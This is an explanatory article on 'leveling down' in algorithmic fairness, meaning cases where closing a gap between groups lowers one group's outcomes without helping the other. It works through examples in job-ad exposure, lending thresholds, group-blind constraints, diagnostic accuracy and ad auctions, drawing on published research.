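# Leveling down in algorithmic fairness: when closing a gap between groups lowers one group's exposure and helps no one

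## What leveling down is and how it differs from redistribution

Algorithmic fairness is a branch of machine learning research that studies how the results of automated decisions differ between groups of people, such as women and men or Black and white applicants, and how to make those results more even. In most of its methods, engineers measure how much more often one group gets a loan or a correct diagnosis than another, then change the system until the difference is small. Leveling down reduces the difference by giving the better-served group less, while the other group gains nothing. The term comes from moral philosophy, where the "leveling down objection" is an argument against valuing equality for its own sake. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, lists leveling down among the criticisms of group fairness measures.

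Take a job ad on a social network. Out of every 1,000 people in group A, 800 see the ad. Out of every 1,000 in group D, 500 see it. The gap is 300 people per 1,000, and the company wants to get rid of it. Each of these four changes would do that:

| People who see the ad, A / D | Change for A | Change for D | Both groups together | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 / 500 (before) | – | – | 1,300 | – |
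| 800 / 800 | 0 | +300 | 1,600 | leveling up |
| 650 / 650 | −150 | +150 | 1,300 | redistribution |
| 500 / 500 | −300 | 0 | 1,000 | leveling down |
| 400 / 400 | −400 | −100 | 800 | leveling down |

All four changes reduce the gap to zero, so anyone who looks only at the gap will rate them as equally good. But a person in group D who needs a job had a 50% chance of seeing the ad before any change, and has an 80% chance after the best change and a 40% chance after the worst.

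The 400/400 outcome, in which both groups end up worse off, has real counterparts. In *Leveling down in computer vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found that existing fairness methods narrowed the gaps between groups by making image classifiers worse for every group. Performance fell most for the groups the classifiers had served best.

A gap can also shrink without closing. Yang, Chang and Chen (2026), in *Fairness May Backfire*, distinguish three cases: both groups' rates fall, but the advantaged group's falls further; both rise, but the disadvantaged group's rises further; or the two rates move towards each other. A move from 800/500 to 600/450 is an example of the first case. It halves the gap, and it is leveling down as much as a move to 500/500 is.

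### Worse than what?

Whether a group "gets less" is judged against a baseline, which is what each group would receive from the same system without the fairness intervention. Leveling down reduces a gap between groups while leaving at least one group worse off than the baseline and no group better off. Leveling up reduces the gap by making the worse-served group better off without making any group worse off. Redistribution takes from one group and gives to another.

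The baseline is how often each group would see the same ad, on the same budget, with the fairness feature off. Last month's figure can differ from this. If the advertiser cuts its budget in the same week that the company switches on the feature, both groups will see the ad less often, and some or all of that drop will be due to the budget cut. Using a figure as the baseline doesn't imply that it is fair. Group D's 500 may itself be the result of discrimination, but comparing against it still shows whether the remedy helped.

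"Advantaged" and "disadvantaged" also depend on the baseline. Yang and his co-authors call a group "advantaged" if it has the higher rate of good outcomes under the unconstrained system. That need not be the group with more money or power in society, and it can change from one ad to the next. *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery* (Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2024) describes tests by Ali and colleagues in which Meta's system showed lumber jobs predominantly to white men and supermarket cashier jobs disproportionately to women. Women were therefore disadvantaged for the lumber ads and advantaged for the cashier ads.

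Economists call an outcome Pareto-inferior to an available alternative if it is worse for at least one party and better for none. Both 500/500 and 400/400 are Pareto-inferior to the 800/500 that the company started with. The 650/650 outcome is not, because it is better for group D. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) applies the opposite concept, Pareto efficiency, to groups. A model is efficient if no group's performance can improve without another group's getting worse.

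Leveling down always lowers the total in the table, because one group loses and none gains. A change that keeps the total at 1,300 therefore cannot be leveling down. However, a change can lower the total without being leveling down. A move to 600/600 lowers the total to 1,200, but group D gains 100, so under the definition above it is a wasteful redistribution, perhaps a very wasteful one.

### The narrow sense and the wide sense

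Under a broader definition, 600/600 could also count as leveling down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, apply the term even when the disadvantaged group gains, if part of the advantaged group's loss had no causal connection with that gain.

*Unfair Fairness*, an Oxford Internet Institute website for general readers, gives the example of an algorithm that rates too many low-risk Black defendants as likely to reoffend. Judges consider the rating when they decide on bail. Engineers can start by changing Black defendants' ratings from "high risk" to "low risk" where the algorithm is least confident. Over time this causes more high-risk defendants to be rated "low risk", and at some point the courts will tolerate no more of these mistakes. If a gap between Black and white defendants remains, the only way left to close it is to change some white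 defendants' ratings from "low risk" to "high risk". Some of them will then await trial in jail, which "does nothing for the disadvantaged group".

Together, these steps are redistribution because they leave Black defendants better off than they were and white defendants worse off. Only the last step is leveling down. The two senses of the term differ in whether they apply to the steps together or to a single step.

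In the job ad example, suppose the company can show the ad to 100 more people in group D by showing it to 50 fewer in group A, which leaves 750 viewers in A and 600 in D. If it can't raise D any further and closes the remaining gap by cutting A to 600, A has lost 200 viewers in total. Losing the first 50 made D's gain possible, but losing the other 150 helped no one. The final 600/600 is not Pareto-inferior to the baseline, but it is Pareto-inferior to 750/600, which the company could have chosen. It therefore counts as leveling down in the wide sense, which requires only that the outcome be Pareto-inferior to some achievable alternative, but not in the narrow sense, which requires that it be Pareto-inferior to the baseline.

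A strong argument for the wide sense is that the 150 people whose loss of the ad helped no one have the same complaint whether or not a different part of the change helped someone else. But the wide sense is hard to apply in practice because it requires knowing what else the system could have done, which outsiders seldom know. Even 650/650 is leveling down in the wide sense if 700/650 was possible. The narrow sense requires only two measurements for each group, one with the intervention and one without.

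Research on advertising mostly uses the narrow sense. Baumann and his co-authors describe leveling down as "not benefiting any group of users", and Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, also describe it as benefiting no demographic group. Yang's group writes of "making one or both groups worse off". Read literally, that would also include the 650/650 case, but their results separate redistribution from cases where both groups become worse off. From here on, "leveling down" on its own refers to the narrow sense.

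### Counting exposure

In the job ad example, the good at stake is exposure, meaning how much a group gets to see an ad or other opportunity. For most ads it hardly matters who misses out, but ads for housing, jobs and credit matter more because people cannot apply for a flat or a job without knowing that it exists. Baumann and colleagues note that people who do not see openings in a field are less likely to look for work in it. Governments have acted on this concern. The European Union's AI Act classes systems that place targeted job ads as high-risk, and in the United States the Department of Justice reached a settlement with Meta in 2022 over the delivery of housing ads.

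Impressions and reach are two ways to count exposure, and they can give opposite answers about whether delivery is equal. Impressions are the number of times an ad is shown, including repeat showings to the same user. Reach is the number of different people who saw the ad (in practice, the number of different accounts). In an extreme case given by Imana and colleagues, a platform shows an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Men and women receive 100 impressions each, so delivery is equal by impressions, but the ad reaches 100 men and only one woman.

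Whether a change is leveling down can depend on whether we count impressions or reach. Suppose that at the baseline everyone who sees the job ad sees it exactly once, so impressions and reach are both 800 for group A and 500 for group D. After a fairness intervention, each group gets 800 impressions, but they go to only 600 people in group A and 450 in group D. This is leveling up if we count impressions, because D gains 300 and A loses none. But both groups lose reach and the gap between them halves, so by that count it is leveling down. Reach seems the better guide for a job or a flat, since the second showing of an ad does less for a person than the first. The second showing still has some value because people overlook ads.

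### What fairness measures compare

Ads are only one application, and the standard measures of fairness cover many others. They start from a system that makes a yes-or-no decision about each person. One of the two answers is the favorable decision, such as granting the loan or showing the ad. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who get the favorable decision: 80% for A and 50% for D in the job ad example. Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, is the condition that these rates be equal. In symbols,

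P(Ŷ = 1 | group A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | group D),

where Ŷ = 1 stands for the favorable decision.

Selection rates contain no information about whether the decisions were right. Recall, or the true positive rate, does contain some. It is the share of true positive cases that a system correctly identifies: of all the patients who have a cancer, the share that a screening program flags, or of all the users who would click on an ad, the share who see it. Equal opportunity is the condition that recall be the same in every group,

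P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, group A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, group D),

where Y = 1 marks the true positive cases.

A system that makes no errors can satisfy equal opportunity and still fail demographic parity. Suppose 300 in every 1,000 people in group A would click on an ad, against 200 in every 1,000 in group D, and the platform shows it to exactly those people. Recall is 100% in both groups, so equal opportunity holds, but the selection rates are 30% and 20%, so demographic parity fails. The platform could restore parity by hiding the ad from 100 interested people in group A. That would be leveling down, and it would also break equal opportunity, since A's recall would drop to 67%.

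Both conditions require two rates to be equal but don't specify how high they must be. A platform that shows the job ad to nobody satisfies demographic parity. A model satisfies equal opportunity whether its recall is 60% in both groups or 90% in both. If a screening program starts with recall of 90% in one group and 60% in the other, it can therefore meet the condition by lowering the first group's recall to 60%, which means missing 30 more of every 100 cancers in that group.

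Baumann distinguishes a fairness criterion, which a system either meets or does not, from a fairness metric, which measures how far the system is from meeting it, usually as a difference or a ratio between groups. Halving everyone's exposure, from 800/500 to 400/250, reduces the difference from 300 to 150 but leaves the ratio at 0.625. This counts as a large improvement in fairness only if the metric is the difference. However, leveling down can also improve the ratio, because 400/400 scores perfectly on both metrics even though both groups have less exposure than at 800/500.

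### Maximizing under a constraint

Organizations build systems for purposes besides fairness. A bank wants profitable loans, and an ad platform wants clicks and revenue. Fairness usually enters as a constraint, a condition the system must meet while it maximizes something else. Similarly, a driver might want to use as little fuel as possible but have to arrive by noon. Among the routes that arrive on time, the driver picks the one that uses the least fuel, with no preference for arriving earlier than noon.

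In a fairness problem the limit on the gap plays the part of the noon deadline. Exact equality often costs a lot and is typically out of reach with finite data, so designers commonly set a tolerance, written δ. Yang and colleagues state the standard problem in this form:

minimize R(f) subject to |rate_A(f) − rate_D(f)| ≤ δ.

Here f is the decision rule, and the rates are selection rates for demographic parity or recall for equal opportunity. R(f) is the expected loss from the rule's errors, with separate weights for favorable decisions that turn out wrong and deserving cases that the rule misses. For an ad platform, R(f) could instead be lost revenue. A profit to be maximized also fits this form if its sign is reversed.

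With δ = 0.1, the job ad's two selection rates must be within 10 percentage points of each other. Outcomes of 800/700, 600/500 and 100/0 all qualify. The constraint does not include the 800/500 baseline or favor the high pairs over the low ones. Any preference between them must come from R, specifically from how R changes when the ad is shown to one more person in group D or withheld from one more person in group A.

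## Why a fairness constraint can make leveling down the cheapest solution

Demographic parity requires two groups to have equal selection rates but doesn't specify what that rate should be, so the system's objective determines it. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* describes the usual aim in the field as reducing gaps between groups while preserving as much of the original system's accuracy as possible. A designer with that aim ends up equalizing the rates in whichever way loses the least accuracy. If rejecting more members of the advantaged group loses less accuracy than accepting more members of the disadvantaged group, the result is leveling down.

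Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, worked out how a court's objective determines what share of defendants it detains before trial. A court could detain the riskiest 10% of each racial group, the riskiest 20%, or any other share, and satisfy parity equally well. The best of these rules is the one with the highest utility, which in their model is the violent crime it prevents minus the cost of detaining people.

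### A lender with three types of applicant

Suppose a lender can distinguish three types of loan applicant. It gains 0.5 units when a borrower repays and loses 0.5 when one defaults, so its expected profit from approving an applicant is that person's chance of repaying minus 0.5.

| Type | Chance of repaying | Share of group A | Share of group D | Value of approving one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 40% | 40% | +0.40 |
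| b | 0.55 | 40% | 10% | +0.05 |
| c | 0.1 | 20% | 50% | −0.40 |

Each group has 1,000 applicants. In the baseline, which has no fairness constraint, the lender approves types a and b and rejects type c, so 800 people in group A and 500 in group D get loans.

Suppose the lender has to approve the same share of both groups and may use group membership to decide, which makes its system group-aware. To close the gap of 300 people, the lender could reject 300 of the type b applicants in A, losing 0.05 on each, or 15 in total. Or it could approve 300 type c applicants in D, losing 0.4 on each, or 120 in total. Any mixture of the two costs something in between, so the lender uses rejections alone. A's approval rate falls from 80% to 50% and D's stays at 50%, so 300 people lose a loan without anyone gaining one.

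The cost difference doesn't need to be this large. If type c applicants repaid 44% of the time, approving one would cost 0.06, and the lender would still close the entire gap by rejecting people in A. At 46% the cost would be 0.04, and the lender would close the entire gap by approving people in D, which gives 80% and 80%. The same fairness rule thus produces leveling down or leveling up depending on two percentage points in the repayment rate of people whom the lender had been rejecting anyway. (Real applicants don't come in three neat types, so real outcomes switch less abruptly.)

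Replacing demographic parity with equal opportunity wouldn't help D either. At the baseline, the lender approves about 97% of the people in A who would repay and 89% of those in D. Rejecting about 81 type b applicants in A closes this gap at a cost of about 4 units. Raising D's rate to 97% would mean approving about 345 more type c applicants, at a cost of 138 units.

A group-blind system can't use group membership, so it has to treat everyone of the same type alike. Type a is equally common in both groups, so it doesn't affect the gap. Approving all of type b adds 400 people in group A and 100 in group D, which widens the gap by 300, and approving all of type c narrows it by 300. To reach parity, the lender must therefore approve the same fraction of each of these two types. The type b loans would earn 25 units in total and the type c loans would lose 280, so the most profitable fraction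 is zero. The lender rejects every type b applicant, and the approval rate in both groups falls to 40%.

| Rule | Approved in A | Approved in D | Cost to the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 800 | 500 | – |
| Parity, group-aware | 500 | 500 | 15 |
| Parity, group-blind | 400 | 400 | 25 |

Group D, which the constraint presumably exists to help, gains nothing from the group-aware version and loses 100 loans under the group-blind one.

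### The general problem and its threshold rule

Yang and colleagues analyze the general form of the lender's problem, which is to minimize the expected loss R(f) while keeping the gap between the groups' rates within the tolerance δ. They write the loss as

R(f) = (1 − k) · P(Ŷ = 0, Y = 1) + k · P(Ŷ = 1, Y = 0).

Ŷ = 1 means that the lender approves the applicant, and Y = 1 means that the applicant would repay. The first probability is the share of applicants whom the lender rejects although they would repay. The second is the share whom it approves although they would default. k, which is between 0 and 1, sets how much a default matters compared with rejecting someone who would repay. In the example, k is 0.5.

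Suppose an applicant's chance of repaying, given everything the lender may use, is η (eta). Rejecting the applicant costs (1 − k)η on average, and approving costs k(1 − η), so approving costs less exactly when η is greater than k. Without the fairness constraint, the same threshold therefore applies to everyone, whatever their group.

The constraint adds a second consideration, because each approval also widens or narrows the gap. The best rule puts a price on that effect and approves an applicant when

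η > k + λν.

The term ν (nu) is how much approving this applicant widens the gap between A and D, and it is negative if approval narrows the gap. The price λ (lambda) is the rate at which the lowest achievable cost rises as the tolerance δ shrinks. If the baseline already satisfies the constraint, λ is zero and the original threshold does not change.

In a group-aware system under demographic parity, ν equals 1/p_A for every member of A and −1/p_D for every member of D, where p_A and p_D are the groups' shares of all applicants, so the threshold rises for A and falls for D. Corbett-Davies and colleagues had earlier proved that the best unconstrained rule uses a single threshold and the best rule under parity uses a separate one for each group. Others had already proposed such rules but had not proved them optimal.

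In the lender's case λ is 0.025 and each group is half of the applicants, so A's threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.55 and D's falls from 0.5 to 0.45. A's new threshold equals its type b applicants' chance of repaying, and the lender approves just enough of them to reach parity. D's lower threshold changes no one's outcome, because no applicant in D has a chance of repaying between 0.45 and 0.5.

### What "weakly improves" allows

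Yang and colleagues assume two groups, a yes-or-no decision and full knowledge of the population, so their results describe the best possible rule, without errors introduced by training. They also assume that people's chances of success vary continuously, which makes exact ties negligible, but they don't assume any particular shape for the distribution. Their results cover demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive equality, which requires equal false positive rates.

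For group-aware systems, they prove that the constraint "weakly improves" the disadvantaged group's rate and weakly worsens the advantaged group's. In mathematics, "weakly" includes the case of no change, so the theorem guarantees only that D won't lose. D's gain of exactly zero in the three-type lender example is consistent with it. The result therefore doesn't show that group-aware fairness helps disadvantaged groups.

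Group D can still gain nothing when applicants vary within each of the three types. Suppose type b applicants' chances of repaying are spread evenly between 0.53 and 0.57, and the other two types' chances vary by a similar amount. A's threshold then rises to 0.56, which excludes 300 people, and D's falls to 0.44, which still lets nobody in. Whether D gains depends on whether anyone in D is just below the original threshold. Corbett-Davies and colleagues assume that risk scores in the population as a whole leave no empty stretch between 0 and 1. If that also holds within group D, then D gains something whenever the constraint changes the outcome.

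However, the gain may be tiny. Suppose groups A and D are the same size, and 9% of A is within one percentage point above the threshold while 1% of D is within one point below it. Raising A's threshold by one point and lowering D's by one point closes the gap by 10 points, nine of which come from A's loss. Under the narrow definition this is redistribution, because D has gained, but it's very close to leveling down.

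Group size also matters, because changing a small group's rate by one point involves few people and so costs little. If D made up 10% of the lender's 2,000 applicants, closing the gap by lowering A's approval rate to 50% would mean rejecting 540 people, at a cost of 27 units. Raising D's rate to 80% would mean approving just 60 type c applicants, at a cost of 24, so the lender would level up. With these repayment chances, the lender levels up when D is less than one-ninth of all applicants and levels down when D is more than that. This seems to help small minorities, at least in group-aware systems where the people just below the threshold aren't too costly to accept.

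Yang and colleagues show that in a group-aware system, tightening the tolerance δ never raises A's rate or lowers D's. With a permitted gap of 10 points, the lender approves 60% of A and 50% of D. Tightening the rule to exact parity removes another 100 loans from A and still adds none for D.

They also examine precision, which for a lender is the share of approved borrowers who repay. Raising A's threshold removes its least promising borrowers, so A's precision rises or stays the same. Lowering D's threshold adds borrowers who are less promising than those already approved, so D's precision falls or stays the same. In the example, A's precision rises from 72.5% to 83%, which could make the change look like a success to a manager who watches default rates. Any extra borrowers approved in D are more likely to default, which can damage their credit records, so a higher approval rate doesn't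 automatically benefit the group.

### When the system may not use group membership

Many organizations can't run a group-aware system. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, bars lending decisions that depend explicitly on race or gender, and some organizations don't collect group data or can't get applicants to disclose it. Medicine is often different, since a patient's sex can be a legitimate input to a diagnosis. Designers of a group-blind system can still pursue parity by measuring the gap on data that include group membership, then choosing a rule that doesn't use membership.

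The threshold rule keeps the same form, but ν now depends on an applicant's other features. Under demographic parity,

ν(x) = (share of A with features x − share of D with features x) / (share of all applicants with features x).

It is positive for people whose features are more common in A, whom Yang and colleagues call "advantaged-like", and negative for "disadvantaged-like" people, whose features are more common in D. The threshold rises for everyone who is advantaged-like, including members of D. Yang and colleagues use the term "masked" candidates for people who look like one group but belong to the other.

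In the example, type b is advantaged-like. Of the 500 type b applicants, 400 belong to A and 100 belong to D. The 100 in D are masked candidates, who lose their loans because most type b applicants are in A. Type c also has masked candidates, the 200 members of A who would get loans if the lender approved type c.

For this reason both groups can move in the same direction. If the lender closes the gap only by rejecting advantaged-like people, it rejects typical members of A and masked members of D, so both groups' approval rates fall. If it closes the gap only by approving disadvantaged-like people, both rates rise. If it does some of each, the result depends on the numbers.

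To determine which will happen, Yang and colleagues compute a ratio for each set of features:

ζ(x) = (η(x) − k) / ν(x).

For a type whose treatment might change, ζ (zeta) is the cost of changing it per unit of gap closed. For type b it is 0.05/1.2, or about 0.042, and for type c it is −0.4/−0.857, or about 0.467. Rejecting type b is thus about 11 times cheaper. Their theorem gives a sufficient condition for each direction:

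- If the highest ζ among advantaged-like types is no greater than the lowest ζ among disadvantaged-like types, neither group's rate rises.
- If the highest ζ among disadvantaged-like types is below the lowest ζ among advantaged-like types, neither group's rate falls.

The example meets the condition for leveling down because 0.042 is less than 0.467. If type c's chance of repaying rises to 0.49, its ζ drops to about 0.012, which meets the condition for leveling up. The cheapest group-blind way to reach parity is then to approve every applicant in both groups.

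These conditions are stricter than they need to be, because they include types whose treatment wouldn't change. Suppose type a consists of two types that repay equally often, one making up 25% of A and 15% of D, and the other 15% of A and 25% of D. The second has a negative ζ, so the condition for leveling down fails. Yet the lender still approves both versions of type a and rejects all of type b, and both groups still end up at 40% approval. Leveling down is therefore possible in more populations than the theorem identifies, because it depends on whether all the decisions that change are on the advantaged-like side.

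In the example, a looser tolerance makes the effect smaller but doesn't change its direction. With a permitted gap of 10 points, the group-blind lender approves a third of type b, which gives rates of 53% for A and 43% for D. Group D is already worse off than at the baseline, and each further tightening makes it worse off still. In populations that meet neither condition, the direction can switch as δ changes. A mild constraint might then lower a group's rate while a strict one raises it above the baseline, so a designer who tests a loose tolerance could misjudge the effect of a tight one.

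Group-blind correction can also require a much larger adjustment than group-aware correction. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) compares how far the constraint shifts each decision rule as the permitted gap shrinks towards zero. The multiplier λ stays below a fixed bound in group-aware systems, but in group-blind systems, for any permitted gap, there are populations where λ is on the order of one divided by that gap. The formula for ζ suggests why this can happen. If every set of features is almost equally common in both groups, ν is close to zero, and the lender has to change many decisions to move the gap a little.

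Forbidding a system to use group membership while also requiring equal rates can hurt the disadvantaged group in a way that neither requirement would on its own. The lender would have approved 50% of D under either the blind rule alone or parity alone. This is not a general argument against group-blind rules, which have legal and moral reasons behind them.

### When the good is accuracy

A lender can always approve more people in D if it accepts the losses, but there may be no similar way to improve accuracy for a group. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, study systems in which the goal is to equalize error across groups, such as the share of patients in each group who get a wrong diagnosis.

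If the system can use group membership, it can choose the best rule for each group separately. A hospital that cares only about accuracy will do this, so the worse-served group already has the lowest error that the available data permit. Unless the hospital collects better data, it can narrow the gap only by leveling down, which means making more mistakes on the better-served group.

Liang and colleagues give an example with a test that is wrong for a quarter of one group and a third of the other. Half the people in each group have the condition, and the best rule is to believe the test. A group-aware system can equalize errors by deliberately misdiagnosing more of the first group until a third of its diagnoses are wrong too. A group-blind system has to treat everyone with the same test result alike, so it can equalize errors only by ignoring the test. Half of the diagnoses in each group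 are then wrong, which leaves both groups worse off instead of just the first, as in the lender example.

Whether a group-blind system faces this problem depends on the data. Liang and colleagues call the inputs "group-skewed" if one group has the lower error even under the rule that is best for the other group. This could happen if a hospital keeps more accurate records for its high-income patients. With skewed inputs, the only way to reduce the gap past a certain point is to raise both groups' errors. If instead each group has the lower error under its own best rule, the inputs are "group-balanced", and raising both errors is never the best choice for anyone who values accuracy and small gaps. New measurements could turn skewed inputs into balanced ones, which makes data collection a more attractive remedy than it appears in the constrained problem, where the inputs are fixed.

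### Tightening the constraint on a trained classifier

Yang and colleagues describe the best possible rule, but engineers train a rule on a finite data set, usually with a simplified version of the constraint. In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, Hu and Chen (2019) studied how tightening such a constraint affects each group. They used a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between favorable and unfavorable cases based on people's features. They measured a group's welfare as the share of its members who get the favorable label.

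Directly limiting the gap in those shares makes the training problem hard to solve. Hu and Chen used a common substitute, which limits the covariance between people's group membership and their distance from the boundary. A person can move closer to the boundary without crossing it, so the measured unfairness can fall while every decision stays the same.

They prove that this happens when a trained classifier has a constraint that affects the solution. Tightening the constraint further changes nobody's label over some range. The classifier scores as fairer and its training loss rises, but neither group benefits. Beyond that range, labels change one at a time. At some of these steps, a person loses the favorable label and nobody gains one, so one group is worse off, the other is no better off, and the learner has a higher loss. A decision-maker who always prefers the classifier with the tighter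 constraint will therefore sometimes choose an outcome that is worse for everyone with a stake in it.

Hu and Chen also traced the effect on Adult, a standard data set of census records, with women and men as the groups. The constraint stopped affecting the solution once the tolerance reached about 0.175. Below that, each group's welfare rose and fell as the tolerance changed, and some settings left both groups worse off than slightly looser ones did. These comparisons are between neighboring settings, so they are evidence of leveling down in the wide sense, but they don't show that both groups were worse off than with no constraint. The constraint is also a substitute, so improving the score doesn't necessarily narrow the actual gap in favorable labels. Still, it is useful to plot each group's rate against the tolerance, because this reveals losses that a fairness score alone can't.

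### What the theory leaves out

The lender in the example can approve any number of people, but a university that fills a fixed number of places can't level down in admissions, because each place that one group loses goes to someone in the other. Corbett-Davies and colleagues built a similar restriction into their test on 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, by detaining 30% of defendants under every rule. A single risk threshold detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Parity at the same total means detaining 30% of each group, which redistributes detention between them. They estimated that this would increase violent crime by released defendants by 9%, but the fixed total ruled out detaining more white defendants without releasing more Black ones.

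The theorems on who gains and who loses also cover only two groups. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2026) extends the threshold rule to many groups, such as combinations of race and gender, and to limits on the ratio between rates. The correction then depends on a weighted sum of the probabilities that a person belongs to each group. The theory assumes full knowledge of the population, so it doesn't cover losses caused by a trained model generalizing poorly to new cases.

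A more serious omission is that decisions affect applicants' later circumstances. A loan can pay for training that leads to a better job, or it can leave the borrower with a debt they can't repay. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) compare decision rules after the population has responded to them, and find that giving more weight to fairness can benefit both the lender and the applicants. If the fairness measure looks only at the worse-off group and never lowers anyone's acceptance rate, both benefit when approving a disadvantaged applicant at the break-even point leaves that person less costly to the lender than rejecting them would. If the measure is based on the gap, it may lower the advantaged group's acceptance rate, so the lender's gain from the disadvantaged group must also exceed its loss from the advantaged group.

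This weakens the argument that leveling down is the cheapest solution, because the three-type example counts only immediate costs. Approving a type c applicant costs 0.4 now, but might cost less over time if some of those borrowers became more creditworthy. Rejecting a type b applicant costs 0.05 now, but might cost more over time if the rejection kept that person from improving. The lender's later gains don't prove that applicants are better off, though. Valdrighi and colleagues show that a lender's loss that counts wrong decisions can fall because applicants have become less creditworthy.

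People may also respond to the rule before any decision is made about them. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026), people choose how to behave based partly on what a favorable classification is worth to them. An institution could then bring two groups' behavior closer together by changing those stakes, such as the size of a fine or benefit, instead of withholding favorable decisions. This may require giving the two groups different consequences for the same classification, a form of unequal treatment that the standard problem cannot represent.

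Finally, the lender's cost of approving someone depends only on that person's chance of repaying. On an ad platform, the cost of showing an ad to someone also depends on how much other advertisers will pay to reach the same person.

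## How ad auctions produce leveling down when one group costs more to reach

When someone opens a page or an app with room for an ad, an auction determines which ad fills the space. On the open web, several companies take part: one sells the space, another runs the auction, and others bid for advertisers. As Baumann and colleagues explain, Meta and Google now do all of this on their own services. They also choose the bids, a practice called auto-bidding. It works roughly like this:

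1. The advertiser supplies the ad, says who may see it, sets a budget and picks a goal, such as the most impressions or the most clicks.
2. Whenever a user in that audience has a free ad slot, the platform enters the ad in an auction against other ads aimed at the same user.
3. The platform bids for the advertiser, usually spreading the budget over the length of the campaign.
4. It scores the competing ads. Facebook's score combines the bid, the chance that the user will take the action the advertiser wants, and the ad's quality and relevance.
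5. The ad with the highest score wins, and the advertiser pays per thousand impressions or per click.

A more relevant ad can beat one with a higher bid. An advertiser who targets men and women equally can still reach far more men, either because other advertisers pay more to reach women or because the platform predicts that men will be more interested.

### Competitive spillovers

A competitive spillover is a fall in one group's exposure to an ad because other advertisers bid more for that group. *Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2019) gives an example. Two advertisers have $30 each. One wants to reach only women, and the other, the neutral advertiser, wants to reach everyone. Both bid $1 for each user they want, men and women visit in turn, and the auction breaks ties at random. The neutral advertiser wins every man, because nobody else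 bids for men, but only half of the women. After 20 men and 20 women have visited, it has spent its $30 on 20 impressions for men and 10 for women. If the advertiser seeking only women bid slightly more than $1, the neutral ad would reach almost no women.

In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) found a gap of this kind in practice. They worked with a website about careers in science, technology, engineering and math, and ran the same Facebook ad in 191 countries, with all adults eligible to see it. Facebook showed it to over 20% more men than women. Men aged 25 to 44 received 38% more impressions than women of the same age, while men of other ages received 21% more.

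Women clicked on 0.167% of their impressions and men on 0.131%, so lack of interest among women didn't explain the gap. Women also used Facebook at least as much as men, and the gap in reach had no clear relation to women's education or employment in each country. But Facebook's suggested bids, which averaged 45 cents, were about 5 cents higher for women, and women aged 25 to 44 were especially expensive. Women may cost more to reach because their clicks are worth more to retailers. At one online shop, women who clicked on an ad were more likely than men who clicked to put something in their shopping cart.

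The careers website paid the same average price for a click from either group, about 12 cents. Women could still have been more expensive to reach, because the website set the same maximum bid for everyone and so would have lost many of the costlier auctions. But Lambrecht and Tucker couldn't see the competing bids, and they call their evidence for spillovers "suggestive rather than conclusive". They found that men also received more impressions on Google's display network, Twitter and Instagram. On Instagram, men clicked more often too, so price may not have been the only cause there.

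In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues tested the effect of money more directly by running the same Facebook ad for the same audience with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the people reached at very low budgets and under 45% at high ones, as we'd expect if women cost more to reach and only the better-funded campaigns could afford them. This is stronger evidence than the suggested bids because only the budget changed.

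### Optimization for relevance

Ali and colleagues also found large gaps that competition couldn't explain. They ran ads for 11 types of job at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, so all the ads faced the same competitors. The ads for lumber jobs still reached an audience that was 90% male, the cashier ads one that was 85% female, and the taxi driver ads one that was 75% Black.

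The gaps were there from the start, before Facebook could have learned these patterns from early clicks. To test whether Facebook's software was classifying the pictures, Ali and colleagues made images 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. The ads with stereotypically male subjects still reached a larger share of men than those with stereotypically female subjects. Facebook was evidently predicting users' interest from the image file before anyone had responded to the ad.

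These experiments are from 2019 or earlier, and the platforms have changed their systems since. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) studied Google Search ads from a US state agency that helps people start businesses. In a campaign set to maximize clicks, men received 55% of the impressions among users whose gender Google had inferred. Men also clicked more often, so relevance may have been the cause. The agency then ran separate campaigns for men and women and spent almost exactly the same on each. Men still received 52% of the impressions, because impressions cost more for women. A campaign set to maximize visits to particular links on the agency's website had shown no consistent gap, so the advertiser's choice of goal may also matter.

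In February 2025 the Dutch human rights institute found that Facebook's display of job ads indirectly discriminated by gender, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender based discrimination in its advertising*. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports that France's rights watchdog reached a similar conclusion in October and that Meta rejected it.

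### A model of the platform's choice

These gaps all arise without a fairness constraint, so none of them is leveling down. To study what happens when a platform has to close them, Baumann and colleagues reduce the auction to the single decision of whether to show a particular ad to a particular user.

If the user clicks, the platform earns α, the amount the advertiser bids for a click. The chance of a click is p, so showing the ad earns αp on average. Showing something else earns β, the value of the best alternative. That could be another ad, or unpaid content that keeps the user browsing until the next ad. The platform therefore shows the ad when αp is greater than β, or equivalently when

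p > β/α.

This rule resembles the lender's threshold rule, but the threshold can differ between groups even without a fairness constraint. If retailers bid more for women, β is higher for women, and a woman has to be more likely to click than a man before the platform will show her the ad. Relevance affects the rule through p, which can be lower on average in one group.

Suppose men and women each make up half of the audience, α is 1, and p is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups. Suppose also that β is 0.2 for men. Without a constraint, the platform shows the ad to every man whose p is above 0.2, which is 80% of men. If β is 0.9 for women, it shows the ad to 10% of women. If β is 1 or more for women, it shows the ad to none of them, because even a guaranteed click would earn no more than the alternative.

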